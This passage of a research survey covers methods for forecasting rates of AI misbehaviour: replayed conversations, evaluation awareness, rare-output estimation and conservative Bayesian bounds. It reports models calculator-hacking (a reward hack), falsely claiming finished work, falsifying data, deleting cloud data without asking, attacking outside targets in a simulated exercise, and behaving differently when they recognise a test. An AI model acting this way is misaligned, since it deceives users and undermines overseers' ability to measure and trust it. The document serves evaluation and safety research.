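| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also underestimated by a factor of 21 the rate of calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents the result as if it had run a search. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would calculator hack at the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by only a factor of three.

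Williams and colleagues expected their simulation to forecast better than an assumption of no change, but overall it did not. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but it did slightly worse on average on the score they had chosen in advance, which is based on how probable each forecast made the observed counts. It had appeared slightly better until they corrected GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which they had miscopied as 74 instead of 267.7.

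The simulation did better where behaviour had changed. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. An assessor can't know before release which categories will change that much. But an assessor who assumes no change can never warn the developer of one, and that warning is what a developer most needs from a pre-release test.

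The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts concerned extremist content, on which every model had a perfect score, so the prompts could not show a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller advantage. Across all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

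So far, there has been little new misbehaviour for the audit to find. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in these conversations, and the audit would have found it before release. They found nothing new in 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, where a behaviour with a rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times. The researchers assumed that their audit catches anything that appears at least ten times, so it is unlikely to have missed a behaviour more common than 0.003%.

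### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people used the old model differently, or because the test setup differs from the live service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. The total error is then a product:

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / replay of own conversations) × (replay of own conversations / actual rate).

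The first factor measures the effect of using old conversations by comparing GPT-5.4's replies in GPT-5.2's conversations with its replies in its own conversations. The second measures the effect of the test setup by comparing test replies with live ones from the same model. If one factor is too high and the other too low, they partly cancel.

The setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the test replies through different software from the live service, a problem they say they have since fixed.

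Using old conversations as test inputs was a smaller problem, at least between models as similar as these. But misbehaviour rates also drifted while a single model was in service, and for the median category this drift was larger than the change from one model to the next. The most recent conversations may therefore give the best forecasts.

### Public conversations and coding agents

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those using OpenAI's recent data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, they correctly identified which would misbehave less, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

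An average error of 2.44 is small enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, which would be useful to an outside auditor. Nobody has yet shown that WildChat works as well for other companies' models. It came from ChatGPT users and contains little like the work of today's coding agents.

Coding agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and online services that have changed since the original session. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI instead has a second language model imitate the tools. This model has access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past responses from the same tools, and read-only versions of online services. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time if the simulator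 lacked these aids and 49.5% if it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. The monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's sessions (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 73 sessions (0.135%) from Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because 34 is a small count, chance alone could have put it anywhere from about 24 to 48. OpenAI considers the result most useful for judging risk inside the company, because outside customers use the agents differently.

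### Rates measured in live traffic

Checking a forecast after release also gives developers a measured rate of misbehaviour in real use. The GPT-5.4 rates come from about 700,000 conversations between 12 and 26 March 2026, with an automated grader labelling the final reply of each. They show how little a score on difficult prompts reveals about frequency:

| GPT-5.4 output | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures in live replies | Ratio |
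|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | About 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | About 330 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | About 60 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% | 0 |

No single conversion factor would turn test failure rates into real-world rates for all four categories. The model failed on the violence prompts more than twice as often as on the sexual content prompts, yet in live replies forbidden sexual content was eight times as common as graphic violence. The model never failed on the extremism prompts, but about 5 in 100,000 live replies contained extremist content.

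Deception was more common than any of these. Per 100,000 replies, the grader flagged 322 for stating as fact something that the model's own reasoning had indicated was untrue, 259 for claiming to have finished work that it hadn't, and 247 for hiding uncertainty.

These rates cover only part of ChatGPT's use, because Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The rates are per reply, not per conversation. They aren't corrected for the grader's false alarms, which could account for the whole measured rate in a rare category such as extremism.

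Some published figures that look like live rates are forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would potentially break the harassment policy. OpenAI's researchers produced this estimate by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations. The estimate doesn't account for OpenAI's other safeguards, so OpenAI expects a lower rate in practice. OpenAI also warns that its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

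### When a model recognises a test

Even a test with realistic requests can mislead if the model recognises that it is a test and behaves differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying so, and changing its behaviour as a result. Of these, only the change in behaviour makes the measured failure rate wrong.

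Suppose a model recognises a share a of the tests, fails at rate r₁ when it does and fails at rate r₂ when it doesn't. Then

measured failure rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂.

If the model recognises 99% of tests as tests and never fails in those, a true failure rate of 1% in real use will appear as 0.01%. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty around 0.01% but would not bring the estimate closer to 1%.

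Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated deployment, so the model labelled replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

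Much of this seems to come from the format of the tests. The model's reasoning often mentioned cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) varied format and context separately, and the best open model then reached an AUROC of only 0.622 at telling tests from real use, while several others fell to about chance. Developers could therefore make their tests much harder to recognise by changing only their format.

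Testers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, to check whether it has recognised a test. This is unreliable, because models can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In every model, the best probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested.

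A model may behave differently in tests even when its reasoning doesn't mention testing. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (labels for data types in code) more often when a task looked like a test. They then suppressed every detectable mention of testing in one model's reasoning. The model still added type hints more often in test-like tasks than in real-looking ones, by 7 percentage points. In a smaller replication with another model, the gap was 65 points. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the experiment shows that such a gap can persist without detectable signs in the reasoning, but not how often one arises without deliberate training.

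Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested give stronger evidence that this awareness affects behaviour, but the effect can go either way. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware. Making Qwen3 less aware raised the share of harmful tasks it carried out from 20% to 42%, which suggests that ordinary tests understate its risk. Making another model, QwQ, more aware raised its share from 36% to 56%, so tests would overstate the risk from a model like that. This may be because QwQ took the task for a harmless exercise.

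The kind of test a model infers it is taking may explain some of the difference. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of safety.

There is similar evidence for commercial models, including the one-line notice that cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes another example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model less often mentioned being tested, and it misbehaved more. Suppressing those features could also have affected the model in other ways, so reduced awareness of being tested may not explain all of the extra misbehaviour.

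Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But references to being tested appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

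A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also make a bad result hard to interpret. In UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises, whose rules didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded this, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. UK AISI is running further experiments to find out whether that was the reason.

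Even deployment simulation may be losing some of its realism. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of testing in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The judge chose the simulated session over the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI gives that figure more weight than the awareness rates because several models produced the original sessions. On tasks where neither model showed any awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so expressed awareness doesn't explain its better result, though unexpressed awareness could.

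*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests a way to find what lets a model distinguish tests from real use. Its testers summarised tasks from real sessions and ran them in a test environment. By comparing these runs with the original sessions, they can tell whether the task or the environment is responsible, and so which to make more realistic.

### What replayed conversations leave out

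Old conversations show how people used the old model. If the new model can do something the old one couldn't, such as control a browser or work unattended overnight, no recorded conversation will contain those requests. In the chat app example, they would be an untested type with an unknown share. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results across four similar models are not evidence that the method would still work after a large jump in capability.

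The method also tests only one reply at a time, so it doesn't capture how the user would have responded to that reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were averages over ordinary users, and attackers adapt much more than ordinary users do. The recorded attacks were tried on the old model, and attackers will change their approach once they have the new one. A low forecast therefore doesn't show that a model can withstand attack, and developers still need red teams to test that.

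Finally, the sample size limits how rare a failure a test can detect. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of containing one. In a service with 10 million conversations a day, that failure would occur about once a day.

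## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

Testers would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Researchers have developed several methods that need far fewer. Some measure how close a model comes to failing on each query and extrapolate. Others make failures more common during the test and then correct the estimate for the increase.

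### Rare inputs and rare outputs

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour of interest. It is the f(x) in the formula for the probability of failure on demand (pfd), so the pfd is the average elicitation probability over real queries.

Two models can have the same average failure rate for different reasons. Suppose model A always fails on one in a million queries and never on the rest, while model B has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each query. Testers can catch A failing with a single response, but only if they find one of the rare queries. They can use any query to test B, but would need about a million responses to see a failure. An operator who knew which queries made A fail could block them, but this wouldn't work for B because every query carries the same risk.

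Over a million independent uses, either model has about a 63% chance of failing at least once (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000). Over 10 million uses, the chance is 99.995%.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the problem with model A in its simplest form. They tried to estimate how often a random input would make a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, choose one particular next token (a word or piece of a word). The transformers always chose the highest-scoring token, so only the input was random.

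Rare inputs matter because a change in how people use a model can make them common. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The model's failure rate in tests could be close to zero for years and then jump.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Rare harmful outputs are widespread. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They first generated one response to each request by choosing the most likely token at every step. They then randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each request and checked them all with an automated grader.

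| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% is a share of requests, not of responses. A request with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of counting towards it. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples each.

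With so many samples, even a very good grader could produce these results by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 acceptable responses, it would flag at least one response to 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. The Olmo results suggest that the grader is usually better than that, because it flagged none of the roughly 2.6 million responses to 82% of requests. Its error rate on Llama's responses could still be higher.

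A model that rarely gives a harmful response to one wording of a request may do so much more often for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the estimated probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one hateful request to Phi-4, the estimate was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording.

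### Forecasting from the worst queries

Elicitation probabilities are useful for forecasting because they show differences between queries that all passed the test. Two queries may each have produced a refusal, though one had a 1% chance of eliciting a harmful response and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict how bad the worst query will be in a much larger deployment:

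1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
4. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that one query in n should reach, by setting S = 1/n. This gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, where a is negative.
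5. Convert that score back to a probability, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three distributions. One of them, the Gumbel, has a tail that becomes a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues give an informal argument for expecting a Gumbel tail here, and support it mainly with experiments.

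In an invented test of 1,000 queries, suppose the worst query has an elicitation probability of 1% and the tenth worst has 0.1%. On the fitted line, −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third, when the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast assumes that it will keep falling by a third:

| Queries | −log p | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
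| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% (forecast) |

A test with one response per query would probably have found no failures here. But the forecast depends on very few queries. If the worst query's measured failure rate had been 2% instead of 1%, and the line still ran through both points, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 28% instead of 13%.

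Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the results were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% across all their tests of the worst query, which included forecasts from as few as 100 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the tenfold range must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

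The method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of the ten worst, underestimated it 72% of the time. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so the first method tends to overestimate the risk. Jones and colleagues warn that the overestimates grow as they forecast further ahead.

A harm rate depends on all the queries, not just the worst one. The chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one response is

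1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance that at least one query elicits a failure can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the overall chance is 63%. Forecasts of this overall chance from 1,000 test queries were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average, so they are much less useful for a risk assessment than one would expect from the 86% figure.

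Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence, which the researchers could calculate from its token probabilities without sampling, but real harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a key term. The forecasts for the worst query were wrong by a factor of only 1.5 on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether its elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

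The method assumes that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution, because it corrects only for a difference in number. Even if they do, the forecast can miss a rare type of query. If one query in 50,000 contains a trigger that makes the model fail every time, a test of 1,000 queries will probably include none, and the forecast won't account for those failures. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but nobody has measured the true values at that scale.

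Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both groups.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, a forum post, extrapolates across models instead of queries. The method measures failure rates in modified versions of a model that fail often, then extends the trend to the original model. The trend relies on an empirical relation that, according to the post, may not hold in other settings.

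### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also uses a variant of the model that fails more often, but it needs no trend. For a fixed query, let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y, and q(y) the probability that the variant gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Testers draw N responses from the variant and calculate

estimate = (1/N) × Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ).

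The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the response's weight. A failure that the variant produces 5,000 times as often as the original counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. This is the same correction as weighting types of request by their share of real use, except that it applies to individual responses.

Suppose a model can fail on a query in two ways, A and B, with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. Here are the probabilities for the model and two invented variants:

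| Response | Original model | Balanced variant | Weight | Narrow variant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.4999 | 0.00004 |
| Failure B | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.8 |
| Acceptable | 0.9999 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | – |

A thousand responses from the balanced variant will include about 500 failures, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, the correct rate, with a standard error of about 3%. Reaching the same precision by sampling the original model would take about 10 million responses. A thousand responses from the original would probably contain no failures.

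Angell and colleagues report more modest savings on real models. Their method matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, for harmful responses, flattery and made-up facts. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. Their reference values came from 10,000 direct samples, so a reference value of 1 in 10,000 rested on about one observed failure. They left out requests for which direct sampling had found no failures, so their estimates below that level have no independent check.

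### When the variant misses a way to fail

The narrow variant in the table fails as often as the balanced one, but almost always in way A. In about 90% of runs of 1,000 samples, B never appears, and the estimate is around 0.00002, five times too low. In most of the others, B appears once with its weight of 0.8, and the estimate is about 0.00082, eight times too high. The method is still unbiased, meaning the average over many runs is correct. But testers usually do one run, and its estimate will probably be too low.

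Nothing in such a run would warn them. A common check is the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ are the weights of the observed failures. It falls when a few weights dominate. In a run without B, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is as high as it can be. If the variant could never produce B, every run would look like this, and more samples would only make testers more confident in the wrong answer.

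Long responses make the weights harder to control, because the weight of a response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model were 10% more likely than the variant to generate each of 50 tokens, the weight would be about 117.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested importance sampling on much rarer events than Angell and colleagues had. It used two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion), and 319 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. Most of these events were a chosen token appearing anywhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens.

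They chose such events because they could estimate the true probabilities without waiting for the target token to appear. At every step, a language model gives each possible token a probability, including those it doesn't output. Adding up the target token's probabilities until it first appears gives an unbiased estimate from every text, even one that never contains it. For the rarest events, the reference values calculated this way had standard errors of about 1%.

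For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in texts of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten in 95% of runs. Direct sampling would have needed 92 million. The advantage over direct sampling falls to about 950-fold once the work of preparing the variant is included. For Gemma-2, the advantage was generally smaller and the errors larger.

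Events that could happen in more ways were harder to estimate. When three chosen words had to appear in any order, the number of samples fell by a factor of 196 at best, and total computation by a factor of 11. For one such combination, common enough to appear in 0.66% of texts, the method used about 146 times as much computation as direct sampling. Real failures, such as an agent deleting a database, can happen in far more ways than three words can be ordered. Yang and colleagues emphasise that a good effective sample size cannot show that the variant has covered all of them.

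### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score s that rises as the system gets closer to failure. With levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where L_K is the point of failure,

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

If each of nine levels has a 10% probability, given that the previous one was reached, the probability of reaching the last is 10⁻⁹. Testers start with, say, 1,000 random cases and keep the 100 that score highest. They copy these until they have 1,000 again, change each copy slightly without letting its score fall below the current level, and repeat. Nine rounds involve thousands of cases instead of billions, although each round of changes needs extra computation.

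Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied this to Wu and Hilton's problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using transformers with one, two and four layers. Text is hard to change slightly, so they changed the network's internal numbers, called activations, just before it outputs a token. Their score was the target token's lead over the strongest other token, and a lead of zero or more counted as a failure. The true failure probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵.

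The estimates were centred close to the reference values, with some large errors for individual tokens. Several of the worst underestimates occurred because the sampler relies on a fitted approximation of how activations are distributed, which was poor in the extremes. The sampler can also reach activations that no real text would produce. The smallest reference values are uncertain too. In the 4.3 billion random inputs used to calculate them, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ is expected about four times, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

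In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have the original model write many responses at once, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method sorts the unfinished responses into groups, copies those in small groups and drops some from large ones, keeping the total weight of each group the same.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished responses look risky and together carry 1% of the weight. The method might replace them with 500 copies weighing 0.00002 each, and cut the other 990 to 500. If the only failures come from 50 of the risky copies, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002, or 1 in 1,000. The estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped, but poor grouping makes it noisy.

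Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model produces a toxic story, a rate that direct sampling had measured at 1.24 in 100,000. Their best configuration needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. Grouping unfinished stories only by how toxic they already were required more than twice as many samples as direct sampling, probably because a story's opening words reveal little about how it will end. Grouping first by the model's internal activations and later by toxicity worked better, but even then the spread between runs was larger than the estimate.

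Testers who sample only from the original model can reuse the results if they later widen the definition of failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate almost sevenfold. The estimates from most of their configurations were within about 2% of the new rate. Two methods with sampling targeted at the old definition, including the one from Angell and colleagues, underestimated the new rate by about 60%.

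### Estimates of zero

Evaluators can easily report a failure rate of zero when they have only found no failures. If n directly sampled trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). This bound doesn't apply when a method steers samples towards failure, because the method may have found no failures only because it steered the samples to the wrong place.

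Liu and colleagues tested three ways of estimating how often Llama-3.1-8B responds harmfully to requests about illegal goods, which it did 0.25% of the time. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a rival method, estimated zero in all five runs of 1,024 samples, although 1,024 direct samples would contain at least one harmful response 92% of the time. The method from Angell and colleagues estimated 0.57%, and the weighted ensemble estimated 0.31%.

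Estimates of zero also affect which method appears best. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the target token, beat methods that extrapolate from activations, and that both beat direct sampling. In Parulekar and Liu's tests on the same problem, importance sampling often found no such input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. The results may differ partly because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula, axᶜ + b, fitted using known true probabilities. This formula can turn a zero into a small positive number, but it can't be fitted this way outside an experiment, where the true probabilities are unknown.

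*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, from statistical physics, which can also produce estimates of zero. When Yang and colleagues ran it with 1.38 times as much computation as their own method, it was accurate for moderately common events but recorded none with a probability below about 1 in 100,000.

### What an underestimate costs

To compare estimators, researchers use a scoring rule, which gives each estimate a penalty based on its distance from the true probability. Rules differ in how they treat estimates that are too low:

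| Rule | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared relative error | 0.81 | 81 | 1 |
| Squared error in orders of magnitude | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 6.7 | 1.4 | Infinite |

Under squared relative error, a method that always estimated zero would score better than one that was sometimes ten times too high. Yang and colleagues therefore measure errors in orders of magnitude and report the error that 95% of runs stay within. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, q/p − log(q/p) − 1, where q is the true probability and p is the estimate. It penalises a tenfold underestimate almost five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate.

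Parulekar and Liu propose a rule with an adjustable balance. For each estimate, the penalty is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p,

multiplied by q^(α − 2) so that the same relative error costs about the same at any rarity. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. Setting α to 1.5 makes tenfold errors in either direction about equally costly, and higher values penalise underestimates more. The rule is also proper, which means that an estimator can't lower its expected penalty by reporting something other than its honest best estimate.

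The choice of α changed which method came first. At 1.5, splitting did better than every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the best of them on the two-layer model. At 2, one of Wu and Hilton's activation methods, which usually overestimates, came first. An assessor deciding whether to release a model might prefer the activation method, because a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. An assessor deciding which of many possible failures to investigate first would do better with splitting, since large overestimates would waste effort. But using a method's bias as a safety margin is risky. In these tests, the overestimates were largest for the rarest events, so the size of the margin depends on the probability that the assessor doesn't know.

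### How the methods compare

| Study | Access needed | Models | Rarest events tested | Source of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Token probabilities, or many responses per query | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others | Worst of 90,000 queries | Measured on up to 100,000 queries |
| Wu and Hilton | Model weights and the exact input distribution | 1 to 4 layers | 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 billion inputs |
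| Angell and colleagues | Model weights | Open models such as Llama-3.1-8B | About 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 samples per request |
| Parulekar and Liu | Internal activations | 1 to 4 layers | 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 billion inputs |
| Yang and colleagues | Model weights | Up to 2.6 billion parameters | 10⁻⁹ | Calculated, to within about 1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Internal activations and control of the sampling | Up to 8 billion parameters | About 10⁻⁵ (small model), 0.25% (8 billion) | About 1 million samples (small), 10,000 (8 billion) |

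The three studies that reached 10⁻⁹ all estimated how often particular tokens would appear, in models far smaller than today's best. For harmful responses from larger models, researchers have checked estimates only down to around 1 in 10,000, because they had to count failures directly to know the true rate. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ for a dangerous behaviour in a leading commercial model would therefore rely on a method used far outside the conditions in which anyone has checked it.

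Developers are best placed to extend those checks, since most of the methods need access that outside auditors rarely have. They could run an estimator on their own model and compare its results with known values, using harmless words whose probabilities they can calculate and misbehaviour common enough to count. Failure on either test would give them good reason to distrust the estimator's figures for rarer behaviour, but an estimator that passed both could still miss some of the ways that behaviour arises.

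## Conservative Bayesian inference: combining tests with limited prior knowledge

Assessors who can't run enough tests to support a claim often have other reasons to trust a system, such as a simple design or a good record for earlier versions. Bayesian inference lets them combine those reasons with test results. They express their beliefs before testing as a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and use Bayes' rule to update it with the results. But few assessors know enough to justify a whole distribution.

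### How much the shape of a prior matters

If a test produces many failures, assessors with different priors usually end up close together. If it produces none, the prior can decide the answer. Statisticians often choose a Beta distribution because it is easy to update: n clean tests turn Beta(a, b) into Beta(a, b + n). Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use three Beta priors that all have an average probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000. Adding 5,000 clean tests to each gives these results:

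| Prior | Confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ | After 5,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(2; 20,000) | 59% | 71% |
| Beta(1; 10,000) | 63% | 78% |
| Beta(0.1; 1,000) | 83% | 95% |

An assessor who could justify only the average might pick any of the three. Choosing the last would cut the remaining doubt from 29% to 5% without extra evidence.

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result. The assessor doesn't have to justify the exact shape of the prior, because every other consistent prior would give a result at least as good.

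### From doubt to the chance of failure

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, derived the simplest bound of this kind. Suppose an assessor has a doubt of x that the pfd is below y, and so a confidence of 1 − x that it is. The chance of failure on the next demand is the average pfd over everything the assessor thinks possible. That average is highest if the pfd is exactly y whenever the belief is right, and 1 whenever it is wrong:

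chance of failure ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With 99% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁵, the bound is 0.01 + 0.00001 − 0.0000001, or about 10⁻². This is a thousand times the pfd the assessor believes in, and nearly all of the bound comes from the 1% of doubt. Even with 99% confidence in a pfd of zero, the bound would be 0.01.

A system that always fails can't pass a single test, so a short test removes most of this pessimism. After n clean tests, the worst case puts the doubt on a pfd of z, where z is close to 1/n. Such a system has about a 37% chance of having passed. The bound becomes

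[(1 − x) · y(1 − y)ⁿ + x · z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ],

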